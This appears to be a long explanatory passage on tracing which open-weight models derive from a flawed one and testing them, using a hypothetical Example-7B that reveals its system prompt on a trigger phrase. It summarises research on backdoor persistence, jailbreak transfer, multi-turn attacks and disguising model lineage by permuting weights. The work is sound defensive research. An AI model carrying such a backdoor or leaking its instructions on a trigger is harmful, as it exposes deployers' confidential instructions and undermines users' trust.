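A valid signature shows that the signed files have not changed since someone with access to the key or account signed them. It is not evidence that the model is safe. Example-7B would still reveal its instructions even with a valid signature from ExampleLab. Someone who plants a backdoor can also sign the result with their own key, so users have to check who signed the files as well as whether the signature is valid.

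A signature also doesn't carry over to derived models. Someone who makes a 4-bit copy creates new files and would have to sign them herself, and her signature can't show that she started from ExampleLab's release. At least for simple quantisation, which involves no randomness, someone else can check this by repeating the conversion and comparing the digests, provided she publishes the exact commit, program version and settings she used.

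In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (October 2026) announced a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper that advises checking signatures before testing behaviour ("establish provenance before behavior"). According to Help Net Security, the paper also recommends that organisations record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. This is good advice for catalogue writers, because a test result describes only the files tested. If the finder had measured the leak in a copy of unknown origin, she would have no grounds for attributing it to ExampleLab. The advice is harder to follow with derived models, because most hobbyists probably don't sign what they upload. The finder can still record the digests of an unsigned copy and state that she couldn't confirm its origin.

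The paper also divides the risks of open-weight models into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias) and 30 narrower types. On 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools it developed with Microsoft and other companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that a public leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, now uses the same list of risks. Anyone who relies on such scores needs to know which files the testers used, because a good score for Example-7B may not hold for a 4-bit copy.

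An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts that went into a model or an AI product. The two main formats are SPDX, which gained a section for AI models in version 3.0, and CycloneDX. Both can hold purls and digests. In SPDX, the author can describe how a model was trained, note its known limitations and link it to its datasets. CycloneDX has fields for a model's task, architecture and datasets, and a "pedigree" section for its ancestors and variants, where the maker of a 4-bit copy could give the exact commit they started from. A company that keeps these lists for its products can search them for an affected digest in minutes. But the author fills in every field, and nothing prevents them from giving the wrong commit by mistake or deliberately leaving out the base model.

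### Example-7B and its copies

Suppose other people have now published four models based on Example-7B. The first is an unchanged re-upload, and the second is a re-upload with the three weight files joined into one. The third is a 4-bit copy, and the fourth is an adapter that makes Example-7B better at answering legal questions. The table compares each model's identifiers with the original's.

| Model | Package URL | Digests of weight files | Digests per tensor | ExampleLab's signature |
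|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reference | Reference | Reference | Valid |
| Re-upload, files unchanged | Different | All match | All match | Valid if every signed file is there |
| Re-upload, weights in one file | Different | None match | All match | Not valid |
| 4-bit copy | Different | None match | Few or none match | Not valid |
| Adapter | Different | None match | None match | Does not cover the adapter |

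The purls all differ because each contains a different account name. The commit hashes usually differ too, because an ordinary upload starts a new history, but copying the whole Git repository keeps the old hashes. The finder can list both re-uploads as having the affected weights without running either, though she needs per-tensor digests for the one with joined files.

The adapter's files contain none of Example-7B's weights, so their digests can't match those of the original files. But anyone who uses the adapter also loads all of the original weights, including the flaw, and the adapter may or may not suppress the leak. Its configuration file normally names the base model, but often without a commit hash, so two people who install the same adapter a month apart may be running different models. If someone merges the adapter into the original weights and publishes the result, the tensors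 that the adapter doesn't change will still match the original's. That would be strong evidence that the model came from Example-7B, even if its page doesn't say so.

Two copies of a model with identical weights can still behave differently. The tokeniser converts the phrase that triggers the leak into a series of numbers before the model receives it. If a re-uploader has edited the tokeniser, it may produce different numbers, and the phrase may no longer trigger the leak. Adding the start-of-text marker twice, a common mistake, also changes what the model receives. The chat template can matter just as much. ExampleLab may have trained the model to protect instructions that follow a particular marker, and a copy whose template omits that marker might reveal them to anyone who asks.

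The finder should therefore record the digests of the tokeniser's files and the template separately from those of the weights. In GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, all of these are normally stored in one file, so editing a single line of the template changes the digest of the whole file. She can extract the template and compute a digest of its text alone. This won't help with every copy, because Ollama, another program for running models at home, has its own template language, and even a faithful translation of ExampleLab's template would have a different digest.

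The software that runs the model can also affect the result. It adds up long lists of rounded numbers, and because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c), programs that add in different orders sometimes get slightly different totals. This rarely matters, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the output may then differ. Programs also have different default settings for how randomly the model picks tokens, and these usually have a larger effect.

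A good statement about Example-7B would give the purl with its commit hash and the digests of the weights, tokeniser and template. It would also give the inference program and its version, the number format, the sampling settings and any instructions placed before the user's message. Suppose the finder reports that the model revealed its instructions on 62 of 100 prompts, but a user of the 4-bit copy tries the same prompts and gets 9. The user can see from the finder's statement that the two setups differ in weights, template and inference program, and can change these one at a time to look for the cause.

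## Finding the models derived from an affected one

The digests in the finder's statement will lead her to unchanged copies of Example-7B. Most derived models have different weights, so she needs to find those by reading what uploaders declare about their models' origins or by comparing the models themselves. Declarations are easy to search but often missing. A comparison can reveal a descendant that nobody declared, but it takes more work. On a site with millions of models, even a test with a low error rate can return more wrong matches than right ones.

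### What uploaders declare

When an uploader on Hugging Face fills in the base model field, the site adds a tag to the model. A fine-tune of Example-7B would have the tag `base_model:finetune:ExampleLab/Example-7B`. The finder can search for every model whose tag names the affected model, then for every model that names one of those as its base, and continue until the search returns no new models.

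Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models has 146 descendants over five generations. Only 18 are its direct children, so a finder who stopped at the first generation would miss the other 128. Five of the 18 are fine-tunes and the rest are quantised copies, and only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own. Laufer and colleagues found that people across the site also build on fine-tunes far more often than on adapters or quantised copies. A finder who is short of time should follow the fine-tunes first, but she can't ignore the rest, since Unsloth's quantised copies are among the most built-upon models on the site.

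A merged model has at least two parents, so its lineage doesn't fit in a tree, which allows each model only one. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes lineage as a directed acyclic graph. Arrows run from each parent to the models made from it, a model can have several incoming arrows, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Part of the paper's map shows about 63,000 models and more than 65,000 arrows. If no model had more than one parent, there could be at most one arrow per model, so roughly 2,000 or more of the arrows must come from additional parents.

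The finder's search may therefore reach the same merge by two routes, for example through Example-7B and through a fine-tune of it. She should count the merge once but record both routes, because they affect how much of Example-7B the merge contains. Merges are much rarer than other derived models, according to Laufer and colleagues, but in the map by Horwitz and colleagues, merged language models had 30% more influence, measured by downloads of their descendants, than unmerged models with the same parent.

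The bigger problem is that most models have no lineage tag. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models listed a parent. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models efficiently, checked all 2,751,212 repositories on the site in March 2026 and found lineage tags on 25.8%. Popular models were tagged more often, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads still had no tag. Some untagged models have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch, so these figures don't measure what share of derived models lack tags. They suggest that a count of declared descendants, such as the 134,553 listed for Qwen, is probably too low.

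If a derived model has no tag declaring its parent, a search that follows tags can miss that model and every model derived from it. For example, if each derived model independently has a 50% chance of declaring its parent, the search has only a one-in-eight chance of finding a model three generations below Example-7B, because all three links must be declared.

Tags can also be wrong. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for checking lineage, notes that nobody verifies the field. According to *TensorDex*, uploaders often copy it from another repository along with the rest of the description. A model that declares Example-7B as its base may therefore be unrelated to it.

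Where the tag is missing, the model card (the description on a model's page) may help, because authors often name the model they started from there. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a very simple method on 2,055 derived models with a known base, listing the model names in each card in order of appearance. The first name was the correct base in 54.2% of cases. A much more elaborate method, which predicted the base from the network of links between models, ranked the correct one first in only 44.2%. Because all these models had a known base, their cards may be more informative than average.

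Laufer and colleagues report that 67% of models on Hugging Face have a model card, whereas Horwitz and colleagues write that over 60% have none. Both studied Hugging Face, so they probably counted differently. Laufer and colleagues also found that nearly every model in a family tree has a card. However, the cards get shorter with each generation, and about 30% of those for derived models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

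Sometimes the tag names the parent but leaves out whether the model is a fine-tune or a quantised copy. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a method that predicts this label from the rest of the metadata. The label helps the finder choose which models to test first, but the method doesn't find new parents.

### How code forks are traced

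Programmers have a better way to find copies of a software project, one that doesn't depend on anyone declaring them. A fork, which is a copy that someone develops separately, normally keeps the original project's Git history, so the two repositories share commits with identical identifiers.

*Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026) uses shared commit history to look for forks that still contain known vulnerabilities. It starts from OSV, a public database that lists, for many flaws, the commit that introduced the flaw and the commit that fixed it. A program then searches the Software Heritage archive, which holds more than 5 billion commits from public projects and links repositories that share a commit. The program follows the history forward from the commit that introduced a flaw, through every fork, and marks each commit as vulnerable until it reaches the fix. It counts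 everything built on the fix as patched.

PANDA, for example, is a tool for analysing programs that began as a fork of QEMU, which imitates computer hardware. QEMU's developers fixed CVE-2019-13164, but PANDA had split off before the fix and rarely took in changes from QEMU. Checking QEMU's repository would never have revealed that PANDA lacked the fix, because PANDA's later commits exist only in PANDA's repository.

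The program started from 7,162 repositories and found 2.2 million forks with at least one possibly vulnerable commit of their own. In 1.7 million of these, the latest version still seemed unpatched. Most of those are probably abandoned personal copies, so Lefeuvre and colleagues focused on serious flaws in popular, active forks and discarded unclear cases. This left 195 fork-flaw pairs, which one of the researchers checked by reading the code. The fix was missing in 135 pairs, a precision of 0.69. Two forks accounted for more than half the pairs, and without them precision was 0.60.

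The figure of 0.69 also includes a correction that Lefeuvre and colleagues had not yet built into their large-scale program, whose own precision was 0.41. Developers sometimes copy a fix into a fork without leaving a trace in the commit message, and the program misses these fixes. The researchers contacted maintainers and received 13 replies, nine of which confirmed the flaw. The maintainers of Sony's kernel for Xperia phones fixed theirs within days, but most who replied said they lacked the resources to fix the flaw. Nobody knows how many vulnerable forks the method misses, because there is no complete list of them.

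This approach mostly fails for models, even though Hugging Face uses Git too. A fork of a program starts with the original's commits, but someone who fine-tunes Example-7B trains it outside Git and normally uploads the result to a repository with a new history. The two repositories then share no commits, unless that person started from a full copy of ExampleLab's.

The program's rule for fixes wouldn't carry over to models either. It treats a merged version of the code as patched if either parent was patched, which is usually right. But merging models averages a repaired model's weights with a flawed one's, so there is no reason to expect the result to be repaired.

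### Comparing weights directly

Without a shared history, the finder has to look for traces of Example-7B in the suspect model itself. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tune's tables still look much like its parent's. The simplest statistic treats the two models' weights as long lists of numbers, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

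This similarity score is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated random numbers. Its inputs are the two sets of weights, in tables of the same shape. A quantised copy has to be converted back to ordinary numbers first.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) uses a more refined score called the centred residual signature. It compared Llama-2-7B with three documented derivatives and with seven independently trained models of the same dimensions. The derivatives scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, while all seven independent models scored within 0.00005 of zero. Three derivatives are too few to estimate how many the method would miss, but even the lowest scored far above the independent models.

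Downloading every suspected derivative in full would be slow, since a seven-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes. modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 megabytes from selected places in a model of that size. The tool also tries to work out the proportions in which a merge combines its parents, which would show how much of the merge comes from Example-7B.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple comparison without changing the model's behaviour. Each layer of a language model computes a list of thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, in an arbitrary order. In a common design, the layer turns an input x into

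D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

where G, U and D are tables of weights, σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a person shuffles the rows of G and U and the columns of D in the same way, the output is exactly the same. But row 1 of the original may now be row 3,512 of the copy, and a comparison of row 1 with row 1 finds no resemblance.

Few hobbyists have any reason to do this, so direct comparison should work for most honest derivatives once the finder has undone any reordering by the llama.cpp converter.

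*Who Built This Model?* (2026) partly uses the spectrum of each table of weights, a set of numbers that stays the same when someone reorders the rows or columns. The spectrum separates model families only coarsely, so the method also needs information about direction to tell apart models with the same base. Reordering can change that information.

### Testing whether two models started independently

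The finder can't tell from a similarity score alone how often two unrelated models would score as high. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) address this by computing a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the models were unrelated. They count two models as unrelated if their training began from separate sets of random weights.

Their method uses the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units, which also lets people disguise a model. If two developers start from different random weights, hidden unit 17 in one model is no more related to unit 17 in the other than to any other unit. But a fine-tune inherits its parent's order. So the tester can shuffle the units of one model many times and measure its similarity to the other after each shuffle. If the original order gives a higher similarity than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is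 1 in 100.

Reaching one in a million this way would take 999,999 shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a quicker statistic, which works in three steps:

1. Take the same table from both models and pair up its rows so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible.
2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, with row 1 paired with row 1 and so on. Spearman's rank correlation does this and gives a p-value.
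3. Repeat for every layer and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, a standard formula for independent tests.

The test was tried on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to store, while the unrelated pairs listed in the paper had ordinary values such as 0.60 and 0.16. Llemma was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2's own training used, and the test still linked the two.

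The basic test only works on two models of the same shape, and it fails if someone has deliberately shuffled the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues' robust version has neither limitation. In the formula above, anyone who shuffles G must shuffle U in the same way or the model will break. The robust test therefore runs text through both models and pairs up their hidden units twice, once using the values from G and once using those from U. If the models are related, the two pairings agree, whatever order the units are in. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as p-values should be, and its results on the related pairs were all close to zero.

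The test also still worked against a tougher attempt at evasion, in which Zhu and colleagues replaced one layer's tables at a time with new ones trained from scratch to imitate them, though they didn't replace all the layers at once. The test can also match individual layers, and it showed which parts of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

The test's main weakness for the finder is that it can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. If ExampleLab introduced the flaw while fine-tuning an older model, Old-7B, to make Example-7B, every other fine-tune of Old-7B would also get a tiny p-value, although none of them came from Example-7B.

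If Old-7B is public, she can check whether a suspect contains the changes ExampleLab made. She subtracts Old-7B's weights from Example-7B's and from the suspect's, then computes the cosine similarity of the two differences. A descendant of Example-7B should usually score higher than a sibling. Upload dates also help. Horwitz and colleagues use them, along with other patterns from the site, to infer which models to link.

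The test also classifies a distilled student as independent of its teacher if the student started from its own random weights. This is correct by Zhu and colleagues' definition, but it means a search by weights alone can miss models she would want to test.

### Comparing outputs

Some companies offer a model only through an online service, so the finder can't see the weights. She can still send it prompts, but simply comparing its answers with the affected model's is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how far other models' predictions were from Llama 2's. CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, was further away than Amber, an unrelated model.

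Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, deal with this by adding control models, which resemble the suspected parent in purpose but are not ancestors of the suspect. They send every model the same T random prompts and record only the next token each one considers most likely. The statistic is the share of prompts on which the suspect g agrees with the possible parent f:

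μ = (number of prompts where f and g give the same token) / T

The test also measures how often the suspect model agrees with each control model. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control, the test classifies it as derived from that parent. The test corrects for the number of comparisons, so that chance alone produces a false match at most 5% of the time.

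On two sets of models from Hugging Face, over 600 in all, the test found 80 to 90% of the derived models with a precision of 90 to 95%, using 3,000 prompts per model. Choosing prompts on which known models tend to disagree gave similar results with 500 prompts. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, so the test's accuracy on a model the size of Example-7B is less certain.

Using more prompts helped the test find more derived models but made its matches less precise, because a large enough sample also reveals small similarities between models that merely had similar training data. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell below 10% on the more varied set, because general models are poor controls for specialized ones. Two medical models, for example, may give similar answers simply because both specialize in medicine. The test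 can also miss a derived model that has been heavily fine-tuned.

Shuffling hidden units doesn't affect this test because the outputs stay the same. Someone who knows about the test could deliberately alter the outputs, a problem Nikolić and colleagues leave for later work.

The finder already has a parent in mind, which gives her an advantage over the testers in the main experiment, who had to pick the parent from a list. When Nikolić and colleagues ran the test with the suspected parent already specified, precision was close to 100%.

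Naming a single related model may be misleading for a merge, which combines several models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that returns a set of models. The method finds a model that is significantly similar to the suspect, sets it aside and repeats the test until no such model remains. The set is meant to contain all the true relatives with at least a stated probability.

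### Searching two million models

A finder's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy on a whole hub. In the larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two sets, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others, but almost every model a finder checks on Hugging Face will be unrelated to Example-7B.

Suppose the site has 2,000,000 models and 500 of them are descendants of Example-7B. The finder's first test detects 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of other models. It finds 450 descendants but also flags about 2,000 other models, so only about 18% of her matches are right. She then runs a second test on the matches alone, which detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

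| | Descendants of Example-7B | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| On the site | 500 | 1,999,500 |
| Left after the first test | 450 | about 2,000 |
| Left after the second test | about 428 | about 20 |

After the second test, about 96% of the matches are correct, even though this test has ten times the false-positive rate of the first. The share is this high because the second test checks only 2,450 models.

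The calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, but both can wrongly match the same siblings (other fine-tunes of Old-7B). If 200 of the 2,000 false matches are siblings, a second test that compares weights will probably pass all of them. It would also pass about 18 of the remaining 1,800, and only 66% of the final list would be right. Choosing tests that fail for different reasons helps, but a sibling can resemble Example-7B in both outputs and weights, so she needs a check designed to detect siblings.

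Chance matches are easier to deal with. If she uses Zhu and colleagues' basic test and accepts only p-values below one in a billion, she can expect 0.002 chance matches among two million models. The difficulty is the amount of data she would have to read, which comes to 400 terabytes even if she samples only 200 megabytes per model. She can reduce this by reading the small configuration files first and keeping only models with Example-7B's dimensions. That would miss descendants with layers removed, and she would need to search for adapters separately.

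The number of false matches the finder can accept depends on how she will use the list. modelDNA is designed to avoid false accusations above all other errors, which makes sense when a match may lead to a claim that someone stole a model. The finder still has to test each candidate for the flaw, so a false match mostly wastes some computing time, while a missed descendant may stay in use unchecked.

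In the example, the two tests miss 72 descendants. Declared lineage can recover some of them, because a model that a weight test missed may still name one of the 428 as its base. The search also covers only public models, and Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and research laboratories hold many more in private. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring the wider ecosystem as an unsolved problem. The owner of a private model can run the same tests on it, but only if the finder's report reaches them.

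## Testing whether a derived model has the same flaw

The finder now has a list of about 430 confirmed descendants of Example-7B, but she doesn't know how many of them reveal their instructions the way Example-7B does. Further training, rounding or averaging may have weakened the flaw or removed it. These changes can also introduce flaws that Example-7B never had. She can only find out by testing the models, preferably in a way that other people can repeat.

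A scan may be enough to detect a flaw in a file. If the flaw is a hidden command in a pickle file or an added line in a chat template, a tester can search each derived model's files for the same command or line without running the model. A flaw in behaviour takes longer to test for, because the tester has to run each model many times and measure how often the flaw appears.

### What goes into a test package

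A test package contains everything another person needs to run the same test on a different model. The package for Example-7B could start with 200 different messages that contain the trigger phrase and 200 matching messages without it. If the finder puts a made-up code in the confidential instructions, a program can count any reply containing the code as a failure. This rule misses replies that paraphrase the instructions, so she should also read a sample of the replies that the program counted as passes.

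The package must also specify the chat template, the software version and the sampling settings. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares three small chat models with their quantised copies. Kaya kept the date in Llama's chat template constant, because otherwise the same test would send different text on different days. Kaya also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest token. Repeating 100 prompts on the same weights gave identical replies every time, so a finder who uses greedy decoding needs new prompts to learn more. Most people run models with some randomness, though, so a second run with ordinary settings would tell her more about what they see.

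Many failures cannot be found by searching code. To decide whether a reply is harmful, researchers usually ask another language model, and the choice of judge can change the result a lot. Kaya's AI judge found harm in 21.1% of one model's replies, while Kaya read the replies and found harm in 38.3%. Much of the difference came from a limit of 128 tokens per reply, which cut off many replies when the model had only begun to comply. The judge tended to rate these as harmless. The package should therefore include the length limit, the judge's exact version and instructions, and a set of replies that people have labelled.

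The test also needs control models. One is Example-7B itself, which should still leak at about the rate in the original report. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the setup. Another is a model without the flaw. Old-7B would be a good choice if ExampleLab introduced the flaw when it made Example-7B from that model. If Old-7B leaks just as often, the test is measuring something other than the flaw.

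An 8-bit copy of Example-7B makes a useful third control because its weights are very close to the original's. In Kaya's study, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts when the model was replaced with an 8-bit copy, but about as many verdicts changed in each direction, and the overall rate barely changed. A single prompt that works on Example-7B and fails on a descendant is therefore poor evidence that the descendant is safe.

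### From a count of failures to a rate

Suppose a fine-tune of Example-7B reveals the code in 40 of 200 trials. The observed rate is 20%, but another 200 messages would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. With an observed rate p, n trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

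For 40 failures in 200 trials, this is about 15% to 26%.

The better-known formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0% ± 0% when there are no failures, as if 200 clean trials had proved the flaw absent. The Wilson interval for the same result goes up to 1.9%. A simpler upper limit is the failure rate that would produce 200 clean trials only 5% of the time. This is about 1.5%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. It is lower because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, whereas the Wilson interval splits it between two. Both limits are above 1%, so the test could have missed a leak that occurs once in a hundred messages, and "no failures in 200 trials" is a better catalogue entry than "not affected".

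Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the finder sends 20 messages ten times each, she learns much less than she would from 200 different messages, because repeated trials of the same message often give the same result. In that case, she should calculate the interval using each message, rather than each trial, as the independent unit.

She also needs to compare the 200 messages that contain the trigger phrase with the 200 that don't. If the fine-tune leaks in 40 of the messages with the phrase and none of those without it, it almost certainly still has Example-7B's flaw. If it leaks in 40 of each, it has a general tendency to leak secrets, which deserves a separate entry.

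Anyone comparing a descendant with Example-7B on the same messages should look at the messages where the results differ. Kaya sent 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and to its 4-bit copy. On 54 prompts only the original complied, and on 13 only the copy did. If quantisation had no overall effect, either model would be equally likely to be the one that complied on each of these 67 prompts, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million.

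### One message or a whole conversation

The package also has to specify whether each trial is a single message or a conversation. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models both ways. Each model received 1,024 single prompts. In the conversations, which averaged five to ten turns, another model was the attacker and adapted its messages to the replies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

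| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

Qwen3-32B appeared slightly safer than Gemma-3-1B-IT in tests with single prompts, but in conversations, attacks on the Qwen model succeeded more than three times as often.

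Cisco, which sells security products for AI, says in its announcement of the study that the researchers used one of these products for the tests, and it recommends that organisations consider buying such products. Chang and colleagues report a two- to tenfold increase, but the ratios in their table range from 1.7 to 8.5. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, both to carry out the attacks and to score them. They report 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 each if divided evenly. If each conversation was one trial, the true figure for GPT-OSS-20b could be anywhere from 28% to 52%. The gaps for most models are too large to be due to chance, but the conversations and the single prompts used different material, so the number of turns may not account for all of the difference. Outsiders can't rerun the single prompts because they came from Cisco's private database.

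Other researchers have compared single prompts and conversations more directly. *MultiBreak* (2026) used the same harmful aims for both and also found that conversations succeeded more often, with a gap that grew with the number of turns. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), a test of older models, the average success rates were close, at 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations, but different attacks often succeeded in each format. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and some worked only as a single prompt.

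Cisco's later tests of 15 closed models also complicate the pattern. In *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), conversations raised the success rate by 55 points for Gemini 3 Pro but lowered it by 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate in conversations was 45 points lower with reasoning mode on, so the package should keep that setting fixed too.

For Example-7B, the finder should first repeat the test in the format that revealed the leak, then try conversations in which the trigger phrase appears only after several ordinary messages, because a derived model could pass the first test and fail the second.

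### What survives fine-tuning

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tunes inherit jailbreaks from their base models. They made five fine-tunes of each of eight open-weight chat models, on tasks such as mathematics, programming and general instructions. Then they searched for prompts that would jailbreak a base model and tried them on its fine-tunes. They report the share of 100 harmful requests for which the prompt worked on both the base model and the fine-tune, according to an AI judge.

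The average rate for the fine-tunes of each base model was between 9% and 40% with a standard search method, and between 63% and 89% with a new method that looks for prompts likely to transfer. So if a finder tries one old jailbreak on a fine-tune and it fails, she has learned little about whether the base model's weakness is still there, since a slightly different prompt might still work.

Tan and colleagues also tried the new method on other kinds of derived model. All of them were first fine-tuned on the same set of general instructions. The averages below weight the eight base models equally.

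| Derived model | Average success | Range over the eight base models |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune, 16-bit | 75% | 62–83% |
| Adapter (LoRA) | 77% | 66–85% |
| Fine-tune trained further on human preferences | 67% | 54–76% |
| Fine-tune stored in 8 bits | 76% | 62–86% |
| Fine-tune stored in 4 bits | 74% | 57–82% |

Using an adapter or fewer bits made little difference. Further training on human preferences, which developers use partly to make models safer, lowered the rate for all eight base models, but only by 5 to 13 points.

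A prompt that works on a derived model may not exploit an inherited flaw. Tan and colleagues also tried prompts made for one base model on fine-tunes of another, and many of these combinations still had success rates above 60%. The rate was usually highest when the fine-tune came from the same base, but a jailbreak can work on two models with no common ancestor, so the test package needs an unrelated control model. If the control fails as often as the descendant, the finder can still record the failure, but she has no grounds for attributing it to descent.

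*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), which studies models that accept images, reports that images made to jailbreak a base model often fail after someone fully fine-tunes it. The paper's own method produces images that transfer better to fine-tuned models, so an old attack's failure doesn't show that the weakness is gone.

Adapters allow a particularly clean test because the finder can load the same base weights with and without the adapter. If Example-7B leaks in 124 of 200 trials on its own and in 12 of 200 with the legal adapter loaded, the adapter suppresses most of the leaks. But anyone who unloads the adapter restores the original leak rate, so listing the adapter as "repaired" would be misleading.

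Backdoors vary more than jailbreaks in how well they survive further training. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code could survive safety training. Many simpler backdoors don't last. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), Cui, Han and colleagues used four methods to plant backdoors in three small models, then fine-tuned the models twice on clean data. The first round used the same task they had used to plant the backdoor, judging whether a film review was positive. The second added mathematics and programming. The figures below, for a Llama model with about a billion weights, show how often the trigger worked.

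| Kind of backdoor | At release | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger chosen to work well at release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trigger chosen to survive training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second round mixed in examples from the first task, as people sometimes do to stop a model from forgetting it. Without those examples, the most durable backdoor fell to 67% in one of the other models. The largest model Cui and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion weights, so these rates may not hold for a model the size of Example-7B. The experiment shows that two backdoors can work equally well at release but differ greatly in how well they survive fine-tuning.

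*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message), much like the flaw in Example-7B. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of ordinary articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model made from a clean base, so testing only its accuracy on the task would not have revealed the backdoor.

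Fine-tuning can also create a flaw. Casper and colleagues cite evidence, including 2023 work by Qi and others, that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. If Example-7B refuses a dangerous request and one of its fine-tunes complies, the new flaw belongs in an entry for that fine-tune. The finder then has to test that fine-tune's descendants for the flaw, but not Example-7B's other descendants.

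### Why two 4-bit copies can behave differently

Quantisation involves no new training data, but Kaya found that it made one model comply with harmful requests more often and another less often. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave a harmful answer in 24.2% of cases, against 18.0% for the original. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19 points, with an interval of 6 to 33. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also seemed to refuse more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

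To find out why, Kaya made versions of the two changed models with altered rounding errors in their weights. Some had the real errors in a shuffled order, and others had random errors of the same size. On average, these versions behaved much like the originals. When Kaya instead scaled the real errors from half to twice their size, the change in behaviour grew roughly in proportion. The effect depends on the particular rounding errors in a copy, so the finder can't predict which way a copy's behaviour will move just from knowing that it uses 4 bits. Kaya studied only three small models and did all the human labelling alone.

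*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models in up to eight quantised formats and found much larger losses. In ten of the quantised copies, writing quality scores stayed within about two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. The worst was a copy of Llama 3.2 1B in GPTQ, a 4-bit format. A second AI judge rechecked 11,470 of the answers and agreed with the first on about 90% of them. All ten copies still showed this pattern after the recheck, but no human checked the labels.

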